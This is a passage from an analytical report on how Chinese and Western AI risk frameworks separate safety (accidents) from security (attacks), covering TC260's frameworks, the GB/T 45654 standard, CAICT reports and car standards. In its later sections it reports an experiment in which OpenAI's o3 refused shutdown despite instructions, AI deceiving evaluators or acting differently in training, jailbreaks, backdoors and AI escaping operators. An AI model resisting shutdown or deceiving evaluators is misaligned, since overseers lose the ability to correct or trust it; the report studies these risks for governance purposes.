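1. Look at the compound. Some, such as gongneng anquan, have a settled meaning, but rengong zhineng anquan does not.
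2. Find out who issued the text. A committee for car brakes and a party newspaper are likely to have different dangers in mind. The name of the body can mislead, however, as TC260 is a cybersecurity committee that also writes about unemployment and loss of control.
3. List the harms that the text names. Injuries and wrong doses suggest safety, and stolen data suggests security. If the list includes forbidden content or social stability, say so in the translation, because English readers will not expect it under either word.
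4. Ask where the threat comes from. It may be a fault, an attacker, a user with bad intentions or the AI system itself. If the text has both faults and attackers, "safety and security" is a fair translation.

Xi's sentence in Shenzhen is hard to translate. He uses the ambiguous compound, and his own doctrine extends anquan to politics and the economy. The only danger he names, in the next clause, concerns human control, and he does not say what might cause it. "Security risks" and "safety risks" are therefore both narrower than the Chinese. A careful translator would write "safety and security risks" and put anquan in brackets.

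## Risk management that separates accidents from attacks

A framework that treats accidents and attacks separately needs two ways of estimating risk, because past accidents are of little help in predicting what an attacker will do next. Qi and colleagues, an international team that includes Jeffrey Ding, argue this in detail for AI. Their paper is in English, and Zhao has since introduced related methods in Chinese.

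They want anyone who writes a framework to state clearly that it covers both safety and security, though they don't ask everyone to accept the same definitions. Without that statement, they warn, academics may campaign for "AI safety" rules that they assume cover attacks, while officials who use the word more narrowly write rules that leave attacks out.

The paper compares the two subjects on four dimensions.

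| Dimension | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep the system from harming people and surroundings | Protect the system and its important properties |
| Threat model | Mostly faults, mistakes and unusual conditions | A deliberate attacker who adapts |
| Problem framing | How much harm should we expect in ordinary use? | What is the worst an attacker could do? |
| Governance and liability | In aviation, standards for facilities and operating procedures | In aviation, passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors |

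The first two rows are the direction and intent tests, so the same event can count as safety in one and security in the other. A form with a field for each dimension can record both classifications.

### Average loss and worst loss

Two formulas express the difference in problem framing. Let θ (theta) stand for the choices engineers can make about a system, such as a model's weights or the limits on its use, and let loss(θ, x) be the harm that follows when the system receives the input x. Safety work often looks for the choices that make the average harm as small as possible over the inputs engineers expect:

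min over θ of E[loss(θ, x)]

E means the expected value, an average in which common inputs count for more than rare ones. In security work, the attacker chooses the input, so the formula has a maximum in place of the average:

min over θ of max over a of loss(θ, a)

Here, a is any action the attacker can take. For each design, the engineers work out the most damaging attack, then choose the design for which that damage is smallest.

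Companies mostly use the first approach when they train language models to refuse harmful requests. They collect many examples of such requests and adjust the model until it rarely answers them. This lowers the average rate of harmful answers across the collection, but an attacker can write a request that is not in it.

The two formulas can lead to different repairs. Suppose an online pharmacy uses an AI system to print dosage labels for ten million orders a day. One order in a million contains an odd spelling that makes the system print a dangerous dose, causing 10 accidents a day. A saboteur who discovers such a spelling could use it in 1,000 orders for other people, all from one account.

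The pharmacy has time for one fix this week. Fix A retrains the system to read most of the odd spellings correctly, which cuts the accidents from 10 to 1, but the saboteur can use a spelling that the system still misreads. Fix B limits each account to five orders a day. The saboteur then causes only 5 wrong labels, but the 10 accidents continue because ordinary customers order only once.

| | Wrong labels on a day without the saboteur | Wrong labels on a day with the saboteur |
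|---|---|---|
| No fix | 10 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 |
| Fix A | 1 | 1 + 1,000 = 1,001 |
| Fix B | 10 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

Fix A is better under the first formula, and fix B is better under the second. If the pharmacy knew how often the saboteur would strike, it could average over both kinds of day. If the saboteur is active on a fraction p of days, fix A gives an average of 1 + 1,000p wrong labels a day and fix B gives 10 + 5p. These are equal when p is 9/995, or about 0.9%, which is a little over three days a year. Fix B is better if the saboteur strikes more often than that.

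Unlike the frequency of odd spellings, p is unstable because it depends partly on which fix the pharmacy chooses. A saboteur who finds that the attack works may come back every day, and one who finds it blocked may go elsewhere. The saboteur could also open 200 accounts and place five orders from each, bringing the total back to 1,000. The accuracy of Fix B's figure of 15 therefore depends on how well the pharmacy guesses what an attacker can do.

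The second formula always has this weakness in practice, because nobody can list every possible attack. A cleverer attacker may still break a system that testers could not. Qi and colleagues note that security researchers tend to reject a defence as soon as a single attack designed for it succeeds. The first formula can also miss very rare accidents, because they may not appear in the data.

### Judging a safeguard twice

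Qi and colleagues think some critics are wrong to dismiss the safety training of language models because of jailbreaks, since the training does reduce harm in ordinary use. They would test a safeguard separately against accidents and attackers, and report both results. They cite earlier research on image recognition, in which a defence that attackers had bypassed still helped with ordinary image distortions. An organisation that cares only about attackers might discard such a defence, even though it is cheap and prevents accidents.

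Watermarks are another example. A company can hide a statistical signal in the text its model writes, so that software can recognise the text later. This helps as long as nobody tries to remove the signal, but a determined forger can do so by rewording the text. A law that requires watermarks could therefore reduce honest confusion about who wrote something, but it is unlikely to stop an organised disinformation campaign.

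Some measures that help against attackers make accidents more likely. Adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, often makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Reinforced cockpit doors, which keep hijackers out, have a similar drawback. On Germanwings flight 9525, the locked door prevented the captain from getting back in while the co-pilot crashed the aircraft.

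Zhao makes the two tests more concrete by listing the evidence for each. Evidence for a safety claim includes failure rates and how many hazards the analysis covers, while evidence for a security claim includes which threats it covers, which attack paths the engineers have blocked and how they deal with newly found vulnerabilities. The pharmacy's record of one error in a million orders would be good evidence for a safety claim, but it would not help a reviewer assess the threat from the saboteur.

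The same applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Qi and colleagues, early red-teaming of language models seldom used the attacks that security researchers already knew. They want testers to specify the kind of opponent they have in mind. They also found that one technical report on a large language model used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never to discuss AI security problems. This count is weak evidence, because some authors include attacks under "safety", but Qi and colleagues also found that such reports rarely discussed a model's vulnerability to attack systematically.

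### Medical devices and liability

The paper's best real case is the regulation of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to do so. The safety rules evidently did not get manufacturers to think about attackers. The case is weaker evidence for two separate systems of regulation, since the FDA added cybersecurity to a system it already ran.

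Research funding in the United States separates accidents from attacks more strictly. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excludes research on protecting them against adversaries, while a programme at the defence research agency DARPA has funded that research. A scientist studying the odd spellings in the pharmacy example would apply to the first programme, and one studying the saboteur would apply to the second. This arrangement works if somebody also funds research on how one problem leads to the other.

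Whether harm results from an accident or an attack may also determine who pays for it. Qi and colleagues made this point in 2024, with several caveats, and described the law as unsettled. In their account, an American court could find a company liable if it released a model with no safeguards and the model caused harm. But if the company had installed the best safeguards in common use and a user deliberately bypassed them, the court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled standard for stopping such attacks.

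If courts reason this way, companies have a strong incentive to install safeguards and a weaker one to make them hard to bypass. A regulator could respond by setting a minimum standard for how well safeguards resist attack. Incident reports would also need to record whether the safeguard was missing, failed on its own, or worked until someone bypassed it.

### A sharper line based on intent

Lin and colleagues build on this work but distinguish safety from security mainly by intent. They expect this distinction to help funders and regulators choose the right tools. Safety rules could then focus on testing before release, and security rules on cybersecurity standards and incident response.

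They compare an AI system to a building. Structural engineers make sure the building stands up, and other people look after the locks and alarms. Neither job can replace the other, but they affect each other, since a fire sprinkler is a safety device that needs protection from tampering. Safety problems can also affect security. For example, an attacker can exploit a model's predictable bias to spread disinformation, and repairing the bias may create a new weakness for somebody else to exploit.

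Asking only about intent is easier than using Qi and colleagues' four dimensions, but intent is hard to determine early on. If the pharmacy's staff arrive one morning and find 1,001 wrong labels, they can at least start with the first dimension, the objective, because they know that patients are in danger.

Both papers conclude that organisations should manage the two kinds of risk together. Lin and colleagues recommend teams with mixed expertise, testing for both kinds of failure, and monitoring for both malfunctions and signs of intrusion. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't specify who should share what information with whom, or when.

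### Two teams with planned exchanges

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, try to settle this with their Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF). Safety and security engineers work separately but exchange particular information at planned "synchronisation points". Johnson and Kelly call this independent co-assurance, where assurance means showing with arguments and evidence that people can rely on a system.

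They had practical reasons for not merging the teams. Methods that bring everyone into one room take a lot of time and assume that all of them are competent, but security teams are often small and short of skilled people. Security patches may also arrive faster than a team can repeat a full joint analysis.

Safety engineers value openness and usually assume that the operator means well, while security engineers may deliberately keep a design secret. Security engineers also have reason to worry about a detailed safety argument, because an attacker could use it to find the system's weaknesses. SSAF therefore includes steps for restricting what the teams share.

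*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) adds two differences between safety and security, one of which concerns redundancy. Extra components of different designs give security engineers more possible attacks to consider, whereas Wu Jiangxing relies on such components to protect against both failures and attacks.

Safety and security also differ in how much risk people accept. Johnson and colleagues describe safety engineers as the more cautious group, who worry about the upper end of an uncertain estimate, while security specialists more often weigh a risk against the benefits of taking it. This is consistent with security's focus on the worst case, because the two formulas describe how engineers model a danger, and somebody else may decide how much of it to accept. For example, a bank can work out the most a thief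 could steal and still decide that a stronger vault is not worth the money.

SSAF starts from a model of the system's design and the requirements that each profession has for it. The work then has five steps.

1. The teams agree on a shared vocabulary.
2. The safety team carries out its usual analysis.
3. The security team carries out its own, independently.
4. Together, they link the results by asking which security problems could cause which safety problems.
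5. When something changes, they follow the links to see what else it affects and update both analyses.

The result is two arguments with explicit connections between them. To try this out, Johnson and colleagues took 27 design requirements from IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, and 21 from Common Criteria, a widely used standard for evaluating security. They sorted all 48 into seven types. They put "guaranteed maximum time", from the safety standard, under the same type as "resource allocation" and "priority of service", from the security standard.

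They then connected the groups in a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how a change in one probability affects others. A security engineer enters the kind of requirement that an incident has violated, and the network calculates the probability that the system has also broken its safety requirements on timing and resources, on behaviour after a failure, or on communication.

Suppose attackers flood a hospital's patient monitor with messages. The security engineer reports a violation of resource allocation, and the network raises the probability of a timing problem. The safety engineer can then check whether the alarm still sounds in time, without having to study the attack.

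The links are the part most likely to fail. Johnson and colleagues made them by expert judgement, although they documented their reasoning so that others could challenge it. If nobody had linked resource allocation to timing, the safety engineer would not have received a warning. The network also does not represent time, and the model of the system's condition assumes that engineers can always restore the system to normal promptly, which the researchers think is unlikely.

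A team may also pass on its information too late, or nobody may have the authority to settle a conflict. Johnson and colleagues expect organisations to create a new job looking after the connections, because some problems will otherwise belong to neither team. Their exercise used the text of two standards and no real product, so we don't yet know whether such connections prevent accidents.

### Putting the attacker into the safety case

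A company that already has a safety case can start with a simpler method. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) take each claim in an existing safety case and ask how an attacker could make it false. Their slogan is "if it's not secure, it's not safe". Zhao's car with the altered perception threshold is an example, since a forged update makes a previously true safety claim false.

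Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the method with an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. The wording of many claims stays the same, but the claims become harder to prove.

| Claim | A question about accidents | A question about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's pump is equivalent to the one the assessors tested | Did the factory change a part? | Did anyone tamper with the pump on its way to the hospital? |
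| The pump has the right settings | Could a nurse enter the wrong rate? | Who can get at the tools that change the settings? |
| The pump will remain safe | What happens when parts wear out? | What happens when attackers become more capable? |
| The manufacturer found the faults in the software | Did the testing tool miss any? | Could someone have altered the tool so that it hides them? |

The list of hazards stays the same, because an overdose is equally dangerous whatever the cause, but the estimate of how likely an overdose is has to change. Some claims are new, such as that the pump doesn't leak information that would help an attacker, or that nobody can use it to attack other equipment.

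The risk assessment behind the revised case has eight steps. The analysts describe the system and its surroundings, identify possible threats, and adjust their model of the system to the right level of detail. After a preliminary analysis, they work out specific attacks and concentrate on those with the largest consequences. They then review the defences, add any that are missing, and report the results. They can match the new claims with security controls from a catalogue published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such as restrictions on who may change a device's configuration.

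The claim about the future may be the hardest to keep true. A pump can work perfectly for years while its protection becomes outdated, and the hospital may then have to replace the pump. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect it to be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test for safety.

Zhao points out that the method keeps the two ideas apart. Zhao's glossary also has the term anquan zhiqing anbao (安全知情安保), "safety-informed security", for taking hazards into account when designing protection against attack. The engineers who wanted a password on the ship's engine control could have applied this idea before the safety engineers objected.

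Security-informed safety is less suited to attacks that endanger nobody. A thief who copies the pump's control software harms the manufacturer, but a safety case could reasonably leave this out. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest including a claim about protecting such assets, but the more the safety case covers them, the more it becomes a security case as well. SSAF handles the theft more easily, because the security team has its own argument.

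The basic idea has entered official British advice. NPSA's *Security-informed safety* (2023), from the National Protective Security Authority, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it doesn't consider security. Twelve years after Bloomfield and colleagues' paper, SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, offers a framework for writing a combined safety and security argument because its working group had found little guidance on the subject. For industrial control systems, IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) takes an approach close to SSAF's, building on the existing safety and security processes and coordinating them at certain stages to avoid conflicts.

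### Two tracks in Chinese car standards

China's car industry already has separate tracks for accidents and attacks, although the names of both contain anquan. *国家车联网产业标准体系建设指南（智能网联汽车）（2023版）* (2023), a guide to standards for intelligent connected vehicles from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Standardization Administration, describes a structure of "three horizontals and two verticals" (san heng liang zong, 三横两纵). The horizontals are layers of technology, such as sensing and control, and the verticals support all of them. One vertical covers functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality, and the other covers cybersecurity and data security.

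Each vertical has its own aims and list of standards. The guide lists ten standards for cybersecurity alone, some still in preparation in 2023. Companies need management processes and audits for both verticals. *智能网联汽车生产企业及产品准入管理指南（试行）*, a draft guide for companies seeking approval for automated cars, had made a similar division. Article 3 required companies to protect vehicles against attack and intrusion, and Article 6 required the car to detect failures of its automated driving system.

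This division is close to the intent test, and Chinese officials made it with existing compounds, without anbao.

The connection between the tracks is less developed. The guide tells the committees responsible for cars, information security and cryptography, among others, to work together, but no standard on its lists has a title about combining the two analyses. According to *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, which proposes a joint method for connected vehicles, if the team that analyses hazards and the team that analyses threats share too little, they may duplicate work, produce conflicting information or overlook how one problem leads to another.

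Some Chinese researchers want to bring safety and security work closer together. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a combined analysis in *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles*. Cai (2025), in *Research on Integrated R&D System Based on Quality and Safety Requirements*, wants to merge the development processes for functional safety, the safety of the intended functionality and information security, mainly because running them separately is complicated and expensive. Although the paper's English title mentions only "safety", Cai still names all three, so a company could merge the processes without losing the distinction between them.

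These questions will soon affect many drivers. A mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, 70% of new passenger cars in China now have such functions. Another mandatory standard, for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions (Levels 3 and 4), takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4*.

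The second standard is especially relevant because assessors will examine a safety case, as IGARR's *China* (2026) reports. If they check it only against a list of hazards, they could miss the attack in Zhao's example. The 2023 guide also lists a mandatory standard for the information security of the whole vehicle, so a separate inspection might still find the weakness, but someone would then have to tell the safety case assessors.

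## China's official AI risk frameworks and standards

China's car standards treat accidents and attacks separately, but its official documents on AI in general do not. They use one word, anquan, which means both safety and security, to cover wrong answers, stolen models, forbidden content and unemployment. They classify these risks by source, severity, or the stage of a product's life at which a company should address them. The documents still treat safety and security differently in places, mainly in the tests that companies run.

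### Version 1.0 of TC260's framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework that TC260 published in September 2024 lists 26 risks. Half of them are inherent in the technology: six in models and algorithms, four in data, and three in the systems around them, such as computing centres and supply chains. The other half come from applications, and the framework groups these risks into cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking ("cognitive" risks) and ethics.

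Both halves cover safety and security, and so do some single entries. The "robustness" entry, for example, covers models that fail because conditions around them change or because someone interferes with them. The training data entry covers data from too few sources and data that an attacker has poisoned. The supply chain entry is mostly about other countries' export restrictions, which are hard to call a flaw in the technology but fit the broad idea of anquan in state doctrine.

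The framework also has 21 technical measures, which it assigns to groups of risks. All six risks in models and algorithms share two measures: developers should make their systems easier to explain, and they should follow secure development standards that remove flaws and discriminatory tendencies. The table below applies the direction and intent tests to some of the entries and gives the main measures for each group.

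| Risk in version 1.0 | Group | Safety or security? | Measures for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model states a falsehood as fact | Inherent: models | Safety | Explainability; secure development |
| Someone crafts an input that fools the model | Inherent: models | Security | Explainability; secure development |
| Someone steals the model's parameters | Inherent: models | Security | Explainability; secure development |
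| Training data is poor or poisoned | Inherent: data | Both | Use accurate and varied data from legitimate sources; filter out errors |
| A criminal uses AI to write malicious code | Application: cyberspace | Safety by direction, security by intent | Protect the model from tampering; control its output of sensitive data |
| AI in a car or hospital fails through error, improper use or attack | Application: real world | Both | Limit the service to its preset scope; trace who uses it and for what |
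| AI tries to seize control from people | Application: ethics | Disputed, as no person need intend it | Filter data to prevent discrimination; emergency controls in key sectors |

Explainability does little to stop a thief from copying the model, though it may help an engineer find out why a chatbot gave the wrong dose. The measures for malicious code fit even less well, because they protect the model and sensitive data, while the criminal is using a model that works properly. A more useful measure, removing features that people might abuse, is in the next group, under real-world risks, so someone who looked up only the entry on cyberattacks would miss it.

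Weapons get more thorough treatment. Developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training (listed under data) and should be able to trace the end use of their systems (listed under real-world risks).

Besides these technical measures, TC260 recommends grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses. It also recommends that the authorities register systems used in certain sectors or whose computing and reasoning abilities pass "a certain threshold". Version 1.0 does not give a figure for that threshold.

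### New categories and grades in version 2.0

Version 2.0 of the framework came out on 15 September 2025, during China's annual cybersecurity week. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released it under the guidance of China's internet regulator. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The framework isn't binding, but within four months of version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force.

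Version 2.0 adds a third category, derivative risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The category covers the effects of large-scale AI use, such as job losses, energy consumption and threats to education. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 already had three categories, but the text of version 1.0 has only two and puts changes in employment under ethics.

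Version 2.0 uses "derivative" more narrowly than much of the academic literature uses *yansheng anquan*. In the academic sense, a patient who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice suffers a derivative harm. Under version 2.0, that would more naturally be an application risk, while pharmacists losing their jobs to AI would be a derivative risk.

Version 2.0 also says more about open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A defect in one of them can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can turn one into a "malicious model". Sheehan and Singer call the countermeasure they quote unsatisfying. It is a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another, which addresses defects but not criminal misuse.

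Version 2.0 has five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. If a hospital's chatbot for drug doses and a shop's chatbot for shoes run on the same model and have equally many users, the hospital's should get the higher grade, because its mistakes can kill someone. The three factors do not include who might want to attack the system or how easily they could. A hospital whose chatbot is graded "major" would therefore know to take more care, but not whether it needs another pharmacist to catch errors or a security engineer to prevent attacks.

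TC260 expects regulators in each sector to adapt the grades, and within ten days of the release it invited organisations to help write a formal standard. In January 2026 it circulated a draft guide to the anquan of AI applications. Bodies from health, transport, education and emergency management helped draft it, as did two of China's largest banks. These organisations are the most likely to know whether errors or attackers are the greater concern in their sector.

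### Loss of control in version 2.0

Version 1.0 listed uncontrollable AI last among its 26 risks and treated it as a matter for "the future". Version 2.0 adds a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. In a commentary quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calls this a "major leap". A new appendix puts human control first among the principles of trustworthy AI and requires that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".

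Sheehan and Singer also quote a warning about "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The phrase therefore covers misuse as well as AI systems escaping human control, as it does in the Tsinghua CISS glossary. The two risks need different measures, because a circuit breaker does not help once a terrorist has the information, and removing weapons data from training does not make a system easier to switch off. Sheehan and Singer present excluding weapons data as a countermeasure in version 2.0, but version 1.0 already included it in nearly the same words.

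A one-click shutdown switch also has to work when the system resists. CAICT's January 2026 report cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, despite instructions to allow it. Engineers would have to put the switch where the model can't reach it, which is a security measure like protecting it from a hacker, even though no person is attacking. Version 3.0, from 2026, also covers AI that deceives its evaluators.

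### The national standard for generative AI services

A more detailed document, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025, GB/T 45654), sets out basic anquan requirements for companies that offer generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, to the Chinese public. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025 (Colville gives March), and it took effect on 1 November.

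The standard's Chinese title begins with wangluo anquan jishu (网络安全技术), "cybersecurity technology", and its introduction refers to new cybersecurity risks. But the 31 main anquan risks listed in an appendix all concern the content of training data or answers, and none is an attack on a network. A hospital that gave the standard to its cybersecurity department because of the title would be making that department responsible for issues such as age discrimination and medical accuracy.

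Another appendix describes how to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The minimum number of questions depends on the type of risk.

| Group of risks | Types | Questions per type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 20 | 100 |
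| Violations of other people's rights, including health and privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All groups | 31 | | 1,130 |

The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 questions. At least a fifth of a 2,000-question bank must come from the first group, which begins with incitement to subvert state power but also includes terrorism, pornography and false information. The minimum for grossly inaccurate content is 20 questions, or 1%. This type applies to services with higher requirements, such as medical information. A company whose chatbot advises on doses could add hundreds more of these questions, and would be wise to do so.

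The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. If evaluators used the whole bank of 2,000 questions, a chatbot that failed all 20 questions on gross inaccuracy but passed the rest would score 99%.

The 90% requirement measures average performance, so it tests ordinary use better than it tests resistance to attacks. A phrase that reliably makes the chatbot recommend a fatal dose might cause only one failure in 2,000 questions, or might not be in the question bank at all.

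The standard covers attacks in other clauses. Companies must audit their software for vulnerabilities, inspect the model regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and monitor what users type for signs of injection attacks and data theft. They must also keep the system on which they train a model separate from the one that answers users. The main text therefore treats safety and security differently. It sets a 90% pass mark for content but none for protection against attack, where it mostly requires companies to carry out certain procedures regularly.

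Political content gets further checks. The appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which companies should update weekly. The library only needs to cover the first two groups of risks. Companies should also write at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoids every sensitive subject would not do well either.

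The standard is only recommended, and both appendices are "for reference", but companies have good reason to follow them because the standard is meant to support the filing process. Alex Colville of the China Media Project notes that a company must file a model with the internet regulator before launching it legally in China. By November 2024, a year before the standard took effect, companies had filed 252 generative AI products, according to CAICT's December 2024 report.

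Colville's chatbot tests show how political rules may shape a model's answers. Colville asked three Chinese models about Uyghur cultural exchanges, and also reports that Zhipu's model, when asked about democratisation in Taiwan, replied that there was no such process. The Taiwan question came from a sample set written with the help of a body involved in drafting the standard. Other questions in the set treat promoting human rights as a possible threat to state power.

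Even with this extra answer, the test is very small. Colville also ran it before November 2025, so it can't show what changed when the standard took effect. A fairer test would ask each model several hundred questions in Chinese and English, including medical and security questions to see whether companies are equally strict about those topics.

### CAICT's process for companies

CAICT's December 2024 report is for companies that make or use any kind of AI. It keeps the division into intrinsic and derivative anquan and proposes a four-part process.

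1. System governance. The company appoints a team with a leader, trains its staff, writes rules and checks its suppliers.
2. Identification. It looks for weaknesses in its data, models, software and computing equipment, and for harm that may follow from using them. A red team imitates real attackers, and a blue team defends the system and searches the training data for poison.
3. Assessment. It estimates how likely each harm is and what it would cost, then compares the result with how much risk is acceptable. Risks far above that level get high priority.
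4. Response. It may cancel or delay the product, reduce the risk, insure against it or accept it. Afterwards, it measures the risk that remains.

The second part clearly includes attackers, but the third assigns a potential loss to every risk in the same way. Suppose the hospital estimates a 4% yearly chance of a serious dosing error that would cost 500,000 yuan. The expected loss is 20,000 yuan. If it estimates a 1% chance that someone tampers with the chatbot, at a cost of 2 million yuan, the expected loss is also 20,000 yuan.

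The two risks would then get the same priority if the hospital tolerated both equally. But the 4% could come from records of past errors, while the 1% is largely a guess that becomes worthless if someone publishes a way to attack the system. CAICT recommends watching for new methods of attack and revising the priorities regularly, which helps, provided someone also notes which figures are guesses.

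CAICT's January 2026 report puts risk management into a larger framework called liang heng san zong (两横三纵), "two horizontals and three verticals". The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development of a model, its deployment in a system and its use. Neither axis separates accidents from attacks, unlike the verticals in the car standards' similarly named "three horizontals and two verticals". So a scan for software vulnerabilities and a filter for harmful answers both come under technology at the deployment stage.

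The new report distinguishes AI anquan from the older fields of network and data security. A traditional security team finds a known hole and patches it. CAICT thinks this approach no longer works well.

Users without technical skills can attack a model in plain language. Nobody knows everything a large model can do, so there is no complete list of vulnerabilities to fix. The same test may give different results on different days. Traditional data security rules often don't cover where training data came from or how a company cleaned it. CAICT compares the older defences to a single wall and the new ones to many pieces of a puzzle.

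Most of these reasons concern attacks, but CAICT also includes failures that happen without an attacker, such as hallucination. In its own tests, language models hallucinated in at least 10% of their outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in at least 30%.

CAICT puts these problems in a single category but recommends different tests for them. It advises companies to run hallucination tests as well as red-team tests. Hallucination tests compare a model's answers with reliable sources and with what the user asked. Tests of autonomy look for deception by the model, for example by misleading the model about whether it is in training or in use. CAICT's benchmark for large models, which has more than a million test items, also separates content from protection against attack.

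In the energy industry, the frameworks that follow from safety and security can overlap again. Companies building new smart power plants require their AI modules to detect abnormal behaviour, check that nobody has altered the model and return to an earlier version if necessary. In coal mines, a scheduling model has to explain its recommendation, and a second program checks the recommendation against fixed safety rules. This second check, like Fang's safety hoop, can work whatever the cause of the danger.

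### Who has to act, and on what evidence

The single category of anquan puts safety and security problems on the same list. A company that opens version 1.0 because its chatbot invents facts will also read about model theft, leaks and faulty software from suppliers. Companies may need the reminder, as American medical device makers did. The breadth of the official lists is an advantage, though no study in China seems to have measured whether companies with a single anquan list overlook fewer problems.

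Version 1.0 ended with separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. Version 2.0 replaced these with guidelines for each stage of a system's life, which makes it harder to find out who should do what. SESEC expects the change to leave fewer gaps, which is plausible for a company that builds and runs its own model. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures, including checking other companies' tools during deployment and keeping logs during operation.

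Most hospitals, however, do not build their own models. When a hospital uses a supplier's chatbot built on a third company's model, all three are involved in "operation". A guideline that requires logs at that stage leaves unclear which of them should keep or read the logs. CAICT describes a similar difficulty for companies that adapt somebody else's model. They don't know enough about its data and parameters to remove flaws at the source, and can only add safeguards such as a filter or a database of reliable facts.

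Large companies have this problem internally too. According to CAICT, the people in charge of AI anquan usually belong to one business department but need cooperation from IT, research and legal, which a small department has trouble getting in a big company.

The standard for generative AI is clearer because nearly all of its requirements apply to the service provider. It also describes much of the evidence an assessor should see, including records of where training data came from and a manual check of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images. But the provider may not be the one who can fix a problem. If it downloaded a model that contains a backdoor, for example, it must still deal with the backdoor, perhaps by training the model further.

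A hospital that receives only an anquan certificate, without any of this detail, needs to know which claims the assessor checked.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Who can best provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely gives a wrong dose | Error rates on realistic questions, with pharmacists judging the answers | Supplier and hospital |
| An outsider cannot alter the chatbot | Attack tests, access records, checks on updates | Supplier and the hospital's IT department |
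| The chatbot does not produce forbidden content | Results from the test bank | Supplier |
| Staff can switch the chatbot off | Drills, including one in which the normal controls fail | Hospital |

The hospital can learn little about the other lines from a good result on one. The assessor could keep the single word at the top of the certificate and list the claims underneath, with a name beside each.

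### Chinese law on AI anquan in late 2026

China has no general AI law like the European Union's. CAICT describes the Chinese approach as a chain of filing, anquan assessments and special enforcement campaigns, with separate rules for services such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. By January 2026, the internet regulator had also published draft rules for AI companions, partly because users may become emotionally dependent on them. Such dependence can develop even when the chatbot works as its makers planned, so it is neither a network security problem nor an accident in the usual sense.

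The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. Article 20 commits the state to support research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical rules, and to strengthen risk monitoring and anquan supervision (anquan jianguan, 安全监管). It also encourages the use of AI to protect networks, which Fang would call AI for security. The article sets out policy but does not distinguish accidents from attacks or specify what companies should test, so the practical detail still comes from regulators and TC260.

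TC260's guidelines on emergency response for generative AI services cover a situation in which it is often right to start by treating safety and security as one category. When a chatbot suddenly starts giving dangerous answers, the company should be able to take it offline before anyone knows whether a faulty update or an intruder is responsible. The cause matters afterwards, because restoring the previous version fixes a faulty update but does not keep an intruder out.

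On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. If the drafters organise these standards by stage, as TC260 did in version 2.0, they will have to decide who is responsible for each stage when a hospital, a supplier and a model developer are all involved.

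## Frameworks for misuse and loss of control of advanced AI

In TC260's framework, "loss of control" covers both a terrorist who learns about weapons from a chatbot and an AI system that escapes its operators. Many specialists in advanced AI call the first misuse and treat it separately. Neither danger fits the division between safety and security well. Misuse has an adversary, as security problems often do, but the victim is the outside world. Loss of control can begin as an unintended design fault, and the system may then work against its operators much as an attacker would.

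### Faults that react to inspection

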